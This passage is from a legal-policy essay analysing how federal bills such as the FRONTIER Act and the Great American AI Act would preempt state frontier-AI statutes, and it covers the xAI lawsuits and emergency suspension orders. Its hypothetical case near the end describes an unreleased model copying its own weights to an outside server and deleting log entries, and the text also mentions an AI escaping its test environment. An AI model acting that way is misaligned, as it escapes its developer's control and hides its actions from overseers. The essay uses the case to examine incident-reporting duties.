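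But the lawsuit has not ended. LawFuel reported in June that the pause on enforcement also covers the new law, and that xAI's 28 days will start when Colorado finishes its rules. In late October those rules were still proposals, and business groups were asking Weiser to revise them, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Jena Griswold, who won the November election for attorney general, will probably inherit the new law and the litigation. McDermott expected xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law too. No judge appears to have ruled on any of the constitutional claims.

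The administration could reasonably count this as a success, since the law it opposed was gone within three weeks of the intervention. It is hard to know how much credit the administration deserves, because Colorado's legislature had already postponed the law once and Polis had publicly supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws. A state whose leaders supported the law might have fought the case.

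### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota did fight the challenge to its law, which makes anyone who controls a website, app or piece of software liable if users can "nudify" or sexually alter images with AI, even if the company didn't know or intend it. Penalties run up to $500,000. xAI sued on 27 July, days before the law took effect.

This time the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government comment on a lawsuit without becoming a party. Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported that the department took no position on whether the judge should block the law but argued that it went further than federal law. According to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), the department cited Trump's order. Its lawyers gave the example of a generated image of a shirtless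 man in a swimming pool, which Minnesota's law would cover and federal law would not. They also warned states against "excessive measures" that harm national and economic security.

The swimming pool example may show that Minnesota drafted its law too broadly, but a state law is not invalid just because it covers more than a federal one. To prove preemption, the department would have to show that Congress had set a ceiling or that the extra coverage obstructed a federal purpose.

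Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on 4 September. xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed it before suing, which made it hard to argue that the harm was urgent. The judge found that the balance of harms tipped "steeply" towards the state (Klasfeld (2026), *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*). He left the free speech question for later. xAI appealed the same day (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*).

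The judge cited a study that counted about 3 million sexualised images, roughly 23,000 of them of children, made by users of an AI editing tool in its first 11 days. Minnesota could easily describe its ban as a child safety law, so the department's filing supports Bullock's view that the order's exemptions don't restrain department lawyers.

### Why an executive order cannot preempt

Under *Murphy*, a federal provision can preempt state law only if it exercises one of Congress's powers and regulates private parties.

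Executive Order 14365 does not exercise any of Congress's powers, and it instructs federal officials rather than private parties. Unlike the airline statute, it disclaims creating "any right or benefit" that a person could enforce in court against the United States. If California sued a developer for failing to report an incident, the developer could not use the order as a defence. In *Garcia* the Supreme Court likewise refused to treat federal officers' enforcement preferences as law. A later president could also withdraw the order in a day, as Jeff Sessions withdrew the cannabis memorandum.

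The Supreme Court has considered a president's attempt to override state criminal procedure. Texas sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder. The police had never told him he could contact his consulate, as a treaty required. The International Court of Justice ruled that American courts had to reconsider such cases, and President George W. Bush told state courts in a memorandum to comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the justices held that neither the ruling nor the memorandum displaced Texas's limits on repeated challenges to a conviction, because it was up to Congress to make the treaty duty to comply with the ruling part of domestic law.

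Presidents can do more to challenge state laws when they make agreements with other countries. In 1999 California required insurers to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs claim on those policies. President Clinton's administration had meanwhile made agreements with Germany, Austria and France on how to settle such claims. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) the Supreme Court struck down the disclosure law by five votes to four because it interfered with those agreements. If a president agreed with China on how each country would test frontier models, the president might have a real argument against a state disclosure rule even without a statute, though a complaint that the rule burdens American start-ups would not provide that argument.

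Federal agencies can preempt state law through binding regulations if Congress has authorised them, but no such regulations appear to exist for frontier developers. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the federal government has a June 2026 executive order on voluntary reviews of AI models and a review framework that the administration had not published by mid-October. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reported that a watchdog group sued in September for records of what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime". The arrangement may put pressure on companies in practice, but a developer would struggle to persuade a judge that SB 53 conflicts with voluntary reviews whose terms are secret.

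State AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress blocks them, as ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) advised companies.

### Pork, melons and nationwide rules

The dormant Commerce Clause limits state burdens on interstate commerce even without a federal statute. That makes it attractive to opponents of state AI laws, and Trump listed it first among the grounds the task force should use.

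In September 2025, Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argued that proposals such as the RAISE Act burden commerce across the country and are unlikely to deliver the safety benefits their supporters promise. It relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc.* (1970), in which the Supreme Court held that even a law treating in-state and out-of-state businesses alike is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Arizona had ordered a company to pack its Arizona-grown cantaloupes in the state instead of at its shed just across the border in California. Complying would have required a new plant costing about $200,000, and Arizona's main interest was in having its name on the melons.

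The obstacle to this argument is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of breeding pigs kept in spaces too small for them to turn around. California imports almost all its pork, so the cost of changing barns fell mainly on farmers in other states. The producers accepted that the law treated Californian farmers no better than others, but argued that it was invalid because its practical effect was to control farming elsewhere.

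All nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws with such effects on other states. Justice Gorsuch wrote that in a national market many, perhaps most, state laws influence what people do in other states. The older cases the producers cited involved states favouring their own businesses or consumers, for example by forcing distillers to give in-state buyers the lowest price. At least as a matter of constitutional law, this answers the objection that California is making rules for Ohio, because an effect on Ohio is not enough to invalidate a California law.

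The producers also lost under *Pike*, but only by five votes to four. Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty. Sotomayor and Kagan accepted that courts may weigh such things, but thought the producers had not alleged a substantial burden. Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh and Jackson would have let the case continue, and Barrett agreed with them that the burden was substantial. The producers therefore lost even though five justices thought the burden was substantial and six were willing to keep some form of balancing.

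Investors can take some hope from that count. They also have better facts than the pork producers in one respect, because a farmer can raise some pigs to California's standard and sell the rest elsewhere, but a developer trains a model once and can't sensibly run one safety process for Californians and another for everyone else. Kavanaugh worried about this kind of influence in *Ross*, and asked what would stop a large state from banning goods made by workers who earn less than a wage it prefers.

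Even so, I think too little separates the frontier statutes from ordinary safety rules for the argument to succeed.

The burden is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, since frontier developers already publish documents of this kind. Bullock adds that whether a safety law will work is a policy judgment, which New York's legislature made by an overwhelming majority. In *Pike*, the Supreme Court stressed that the case did not involve safety legislation, a field where it had long accepted local regulation. Bullock expects the frontier laws to survive, but accepts that a state would probably lose if it put heavy duties on out-of-state developers and exempted its own.

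Illinois's yearly audit costs more than publishing a framework, so the federal government is more likely to challenge it. A state rule that delayed a model's release everywhere would be even more likely to draw a challenge, because customers in other states would also have to wait.

SB 53 has a more specific weakness. It lacks the limit in California's pork law, which applied only to meat sold in the state. In *Ross*, Gorsuch distinguished the pork law from the Illinois law in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), which let the state block company takeovers even when none of the shareholders lived there. He described the Illinois law as directly regulating out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state. A developer with no Californian offices or customers could rely on that distinction. California could remove the problem by copying New York's territorial clause, which would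 exempt few developers.

Gorsuch also reminded the pork producers that Congress could displace California's rule and that they were free to ask it to. AI companies have been asking Congress to act, and so have some of the officials who enforce state law. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to immediately establish a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). The group included Keith Ellison, who was defending Minnesota's nudification ban against xAI at the time.

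## Federal AI bills and what each would leave to the states

Since 2025, members of Congress have proposed several AI laws, each of which would divide authority between the federal and state governments differently. The first would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The latest would let states keep rules stricter than the federal ones. None had become law by early December 2026.

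### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have barred states from enforcing laws that regulated AI models or automated decision systems for ten years, without replacing them with federal safety rules. The clause exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy, laws that treated AI like any other technology, and any state provision to the extent that breaking it carried a criminal penalty.

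The criminal exemption presumably protected state laws against crimes such as making sexual images of children with AI. But it depended on the type of penalty rather than the subject of the law, so a state could have escaped the moratorium by attaching criminal penalties to its AI rules. California's SB 53 relies on civil penalties, so the moratorium would have made it unenforceable. If the legislature had made it a misdemeanour not to publish a safety framework, that duty would have survived. The moratorium was meant to spare AI companies from state regulation, but the exemption would have encouraged states to threaten the companies' executives with jail.

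Senators rewrote the clause as a condition on federal broadband money. A late deal to shorten its term to five years collapsed, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The vote is weak evidence of how senators would treat a bill that replaced state rules with federal ones, since this clause included no federal rules.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had led the effort to remove the moratorium, released her own draft in March 2026. It would limit state regulation of AI development but keep some state consumer protection powers, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Two Democrats instead proposed the GUARDRAILS Act, which would repeal Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws (Office of Sen. Chris Murphy's *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*). Repeal would end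 the executive branch's threats to withhold grants under that order, but a later Congress could still preempt the same state laws.

### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, and Trahan had already drawn considerable criticism for that provision, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

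Under the draft, Congress would govern how companies build models, while states could regulate how models are used once deployed. States would also keep their common law, including product liability, and general laws on subjects such as civil rights, privacy and copyright.

According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the draft bill would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier statutes by putting similar duties into federal law. It would also preempt a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another that requires large AI services to watermark the images, audio and video they generate.

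Accounts differed on whether the draft would preempt the three state frontier statutes. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override Illinois's law, while DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concluded that it could preempt all three. DLA Piper's reading fits the draft better, because the three statutes impose duties on developers. If their contents moved into federal law, a state could not add to them while the preemption lasted. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, objected to this in the Examiner, saying that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

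Trahan's office called the arrangement cooperative federalism and compared it to a 1998 law on children's online privacy and to the Clean Air Act. Only the first comparison is close. State attorneys general can enforce the federal privacy rules for children, as they could have enforced the rules in the draft. But the Clean Air Act generally lets states set stricter pollution limits for factories than the federal ones, and the draft would not have let states set stricter limits for AI models.

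The preemption would have expired after three years, and states could then have added their own rules again. The federal duties apparently would not have expired. Trahan's office presented the expiry date as a way to make Congress revisit the question. It would also have given developers a strong reason to lobby for an extension and states a reason not to repeal their statutes in the meantime.

### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

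Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), in July with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). FRONTIER stands for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. Every frontier developer must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit and register with the Commerce Department. The large tier covers companies that, over three years, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, so it would include heavily funded start-ups that the states' $500 million revenue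 threshold misses. The top tier covers companies that earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. They must hire a federally licensed verification organisation to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The three state laws have no comparable test, because their audits and penalties mainly concern whether a company kept its own promises.

In exchange, section 9 bars states and cities from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets.

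But the word "new" may not have the effect the sponsors intend. California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new because they took effect before the federal Act. Developers would answer that this reading makes "enforce" nearly redundant, and would cite the summary. The developers would probably win, but judges who put little weight on a sponsor's explanation might find the question hard. Congress could avoid the dispute by deleting "new".

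Section 9 would also preempt state rules that go beyond the federal duties. It covers reports to a state about "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whereas the federal duty applies only to critical incidents with frontier models. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. A state might therefore be unable to make a small company report a serious failure, even if federal law doesn't require a report either. A judge could read the provision more narrowly because its heading refers to frontier AI.

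Section 9 has no delayed start, so it would apply from enactment. But the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up the system for receiving incident reports, and existing large developers would have a year to publish frameworks and begin audits. Until then, California could no longer require frameworks or incident reports, and the federal replacements would not yet apply. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that even 180 days is optimistic because the bill gives the new office no budget or hiring powers. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until the equivalent federal one begins.

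The savings clause preserves four kinds of state law:

- generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers
- rules on how businesses and individuals deploy and use AI, including consumer, civil rights and criminal laws, if they put no duties on developers about building, testing or releasing models
- laws protecting minors
- rules on a state's own purchase and use of AI

A state could still charge an AI company with manslaughter or fraud. California's and Illinois's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because retaliation against an employee is outside the three preempted subjects. Those protections matter because the bill has none. It would let any member of the public confidentially report a critical incident to the Commerce Department, but an employee would have no such route for reporting a missing framework or a misleading audit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's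 *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* therefore slightly overstates the problem when it objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

The savings clause provides only that nothing "in this section" affects those state powers, so it does not limit the rest of the Act. Another section gives licensed verification organisations immunity from state and federal damages claims for losses caused by a catastrophic risk in a model they assessed, except for federal claims for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. That immunity displaces ordinary negligence law, which applies to everyone and which section 9 appears to preserve. A court could also find implied preemption despite the savings clause, as the Supreme Court did in *Geier*.

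The July bill would preempt state law on fewer subjects than the June draft, but its preemption would be permanent, while the June draft's would have expired. Many critics still preferred the July bill. According to Capitol Releases, a press-release archive, the consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft because it would shut states out of even light transparency and evaluation rules, but endorsed the July bill after the sponsors limited preemption to catastrophic risk. In a statement also carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of the audit research group AVERI called the July bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far but asked for further changes.

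### State attorneys general and the stay

States would lose their own frontier statutes but could help enforce the federal one. A state attorney general who opted in would receive the incident reports and risk summaries that developers send to the Commerce Department. The attorney general could also sue for an injunction and for the federal penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. This concurrent enforcement doesn't violate the rule against commandeering because states choose whether to take part.

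Before suing, the state must normally send its complaint to the US Attorney General, who may join the case. If the US Attorney General has already sued the developer, no state may sue under the Act over the same violations. If the state sued first and a federal suit follows, the court must suspend the state's case on the violations both suits cover. The state may resume if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits.

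Under dual sovereignty, Alabama's conviction of Terance Gamble did not stop the federal case, and a federal conviction would not have stopped Alabama's, because each government was enforcing its own law. Under the FRONTIER Act there would be only one law and one violation, and the federal suit would take priority even if the state had discovered the problem and filed first. Federal prosecutors following the Petite policy presume that an earlier state case has satisfied the federal interest, but the Act has no test of whether a federal suit has satisfied the state's interest.

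The stay goes further than the children's privacy law that Trahan's office cited for the June draft. That law bars new state suits while a federal one is pending, but does not suspend state suits already under way.

The stay is defensible because two officials should not collect the same federal penalty twice, and conflicting rulings on what a framework must contain would defeat the purpose of a national standard. But federal officials could abuse it by suing a developer they wanted to protect and settling for a small sum. That would probably end the state's case, because a binding settlement would likely count as a resolution on the merits. The bill does not require a judge to ask whether the settlement was adequate. The state could still sue under its general laws, such as consumer fraud statutes, because the stay applies only to suits under the Act.

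The state role is also weaker than it looks because it depends on Commerce Department regulations. Attorneys general may opt in "pursuant to" those regulations, but the department "may" write them, which means it doesn't have to, and it has no deadline. An administration opposed to state enforcement could leave them unwritten and then argue that no state had validly opted in. Trahan's office had defended joint enforcement in June on the ground that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". To avoid that, the bill would need to let states opt in without waiting for the department.

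The bill gives federal suits priority over state suits but has no rule for what happens if California, New York and Illinois all sue over one late report. The text doesn't forbid each state from collecting the full penalty for that single federal violation, but a court would probably not allow it.

### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act creates only one new crime, wilfully violating an emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce may issue such an order to make a developer stop or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

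The Secretary can start with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. It ends sooner if the Secretary issues a final order or if a week passes after the decision on a hearing the developer requested. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with new findings. The developer can request a hearing within the department and challenge a final order in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C.

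Breaking an order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million per day. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order, or directs someone else to, faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation and up to ten years in prison. State attorneys general have no part in enforcing these orders, and under section 3231 of Title 18 only federal courts could try the crime.

The criminal-law comparison fits this provision well. If an executive kept a suspended model running and the model helped someone kill people, federal prosecutors could charge the executive with breaching the suspension order, and a state could charge manslaughter. Under *Gamble*, these would be separate offences against different sovereigns, and the savings clause preserves the state's homicide law.

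States might even be able to halt a model themselves. Federal officials, including the president, may restrict a model on these grounds only through the emergency section, which does not mention the states. Section 9 bars state approval requirements but not every state order to stop. The bill would therefore not expressly preempt Florida's request for a court order against OpenAI if the request rested on laws that bind all businesses. OpenAI could still argue that Congress had set careful limits on emergency orders and that a state order without those limits obstructed Congress's plan. That would be a serious argument after *Arizona v. United States* and *Gade*.

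### Federal floors and a Congress about to end

In September the bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. That month Trahan and Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan group that urged House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

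In October Politico published a bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. The bill used the states' threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage (Kyrylenko, 2026, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*). The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that the government could block a model only by proving to a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Commerce Department could act first and defend its order later. The leaked bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, which is important because the reach of a preemption clause can depend on a few words.

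On 19 November Trahan proposed revisions that would turn the FRONTIER Act into a federal floor. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would also set a floor (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Maloy is a Republican from Utah, so support for a floor isn't confined to Democrats.

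Even if a bill's outline calls it a floor, a developer could still rely on *Geier* to argue in court that Congress had weighed each duty and that stricter state duties upset the balance it chose. To prevent this, the final text would need to say that a state law does not conflict with the Act merely because it is stricter.

Talks in the Senate have stalled. In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Any bill that does not pass by the end of this Congress on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the change could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws. A federal floor should have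 better prospects with those majorities than a ceiling, though it would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

### A criminal ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) reported that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the next Congress.

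A criminal ban would fit dual sovereignty better than reporting duties do. A state could pass a matching crime, and both governments could prosecute the same act without relying on reports filed with the other. But the likely defendants would be a few large companies, so state courts would not handle most of the cases as they do with robbery. The precursor traits would need technical definitions, and if these differed slightly between states, the same research project could be a crime in one and legal in another. National security would also invite the argument from *Nelson* that the subject is federal. The drug laws are a better guide than robbery, because a federal schedule defines what is banned and section 903 of the Controlled Substances Act leaves room for state crimes that don't conflict with the Act.

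### The copied model under federal law

In the example from the state statutes, engineers discovered at noon on Monday 1 March 2027 that an unreleased model had started copying its own weights to an outside server and deleted the log entries. Suppose Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act early enough for the federal reporting system to be running by then.

The incident would be much easier to classify under the federal bill than under state law. Both define a deceptive model in the same way, including the difficult requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk". But the federal bill also counts unauthorised copying of weights and loss of control as critical incidents even if nobody has been hurt, while the state laws count them only when they lead to death or injury. So the developer could not avoid reporting by persuading itself that the deception had not made a disaster more likely.

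The wider definition would probably cover other cases that state laws miss. When Representative Erin Houchin and her fellow sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, she mentioned an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. A breakout like that could qualify as loss of control without deception or injury, although the bill does not define "loss of control."

A federal ceiling would have different consequences from a federal floor. The last column of the table assumes that Trahan's November revisions kept the July deadlines and penalties. The penalty row assumes that silence continues for thirty days after the federal deadline and that each state treats it as one first violation.

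| | State laws alone | FRONTIER Act as introduced | FRONTIER Act as a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reports due | New York and Illinois, 4 March; California, 16 March | Commerce Department, 4 March | Commerce Department, 4 March, plus the state reports |
| Alert if lives are at imminent risk | 2 March | 2 March | 2 March |
| Maximum penalty for silence | $3 million | $30 million | $33 million |
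| Who may sue | Each state, under its own law | US Attorney General or opted-in states, under federal law | Both governments, under their own laws |

Under the bill as introduced, the developer would send one report to the federal government by noon on Thursday, and the Commerce Department would pass it to states that had opted in. If the developer didn't report, the penalty after thirty days could be ten times the combined state total, and it would keep growing. On paper, replacing the state laws would strengthen enforcement against this developer.

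But the states' use of that power would depend on the federal government. Suppose California opted in and sued in April over a failure to report, and the Justice Department sued over the same failure in May. California's case would stop. If the department then settled for $100,000, California would probably get nothing more under the Act. The state could not fall back on SB 53's reporting duty, because section 9 would have displaced it.

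If federal law set only a floor, California could sue under SB 53 while the federal case continued. The July bill's stay covers only suits brought under the Act, so it would not suspend a suit under a state's own statute. Unless the revisions extended the stay to such suits, dual sovereignty would apply again, and a weak federal settlement would not bind the state. But the developer would face two sets of penalties, and neither law would require a court to reduce one to account for the other.

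The extra paperwork could be small, because the states' equivalence clauses might let the federal report replace the state reports. The federal deadline is stricter than California's and the same as New York's. The federal audit closely resembles Illinois's, so Illinois might accept the federal standard as compliance with its whole Act. These clauses would matter only if the federal law set a floor and left the state laws in force.

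A ceiling would also narrow the ban on false statements. The federal ban covers only knowing falsehoods in a transparency report. If the company falsely told a newspaper that no model had ever got past its monitoring, it would break all three state bans but not the federal one. A state might still use its general law on deceptive business practices if it could show that the claim misled customers.

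If the escaped copy posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Department could suspend the original model, and the order would also cover modified versions and later models trained substantially on its outputs. A manager who told engineers to keep using a suspended model would risk prison. State officials could not issue the federal order, but a state attorney general who had opted in would know about the incident.

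### Three ways to divide the subject

Under one proposal, states would punish harmful uses of AI and Congress would govern how companies develop models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued for this division, and the White House framework is similar. The proposal is attractive because a state can punish fraud or stalking inside its borders without forcing a company to redesign a product for the whole country. Courts have drawn a similar division in workplace safety.

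The best objection is that the most dangerous events may happen before anyone outside the company uses the model. The copied weights in the example had no customer and no victim, so a state that could punish only harmful use would have had nothing to punish. If the copy later helped kill thousands of people, the developer might be unable to pay for the harm, and any state penalty would come too late to prevent the deaths. Supporters of limiting states to harmful use can answer that Congress would regulate development instead, but the 2025 moratorium would have limited the states without giving federal agencies anything to enforce.

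The boundary between development and deployment is also hard to draw. Trahan's office classified California's watermarking rule as regulating model development, although the rule concerns images and sound that a deployed service produces for its users. If the sponsors' own example is debatable, companies will argue that other rules on deployed products also regulate development.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judges the Great American AI Act the best federal safety framework proposed up to then, but thinks it would have done more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption. He favours a gradual approach in which Congress would preempt only the state rules that had caused problems. This would protect useful state laws from an ill-informed federal statute. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors moved some way towards this approach when they limited preemption to three subjects.

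Gradual preemption works only if Congress keeps returning to the subject. Since 2025 members have proposed a moratorium, written several drafts and introduced a bill, but Congress has not enacted a statute. If it passes only one AI law in a decade, a narrow preemption clause could leave serious conflicts between states unresolved for years, which gives supporters of uniform rules reason to ask for everything at once. The choice between a narrow and a broad clause depends on which mistake is easier to correct. Congress can widen a clause that proves too narrow whenever a costly conflict appears, and companies would press it to do so. A clause that proves too broad would be harder to correct, because states could not run the experiments that might show it was a mistake, and the people who benefited from the lost state rules would be less organised than the companies.

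Under the simpler test in the Carnegie Endowment's historical study, Congress must replace the state laws it displaces with a federal rule. The moratorium fails this test. The FRONTIER Act passes for frontier developers only once their federal duties begin, and it fails for smaller companies whose state incident-reporting requirements it may preempt without replacing.

A critic could reply that Congress's usual practice was not necessarily wise. Congress has also displaced state law while removing federal controls, as it did for airlines in 1978, and many people think that worked. That is a weak analogy for safety, because airline deregulation freed prices and routes but left the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify aircraft. A closer parallel for AI would preempt state rules on a model's price or the markets it may enter, and keep a safety regulator as demanding as the FAA.
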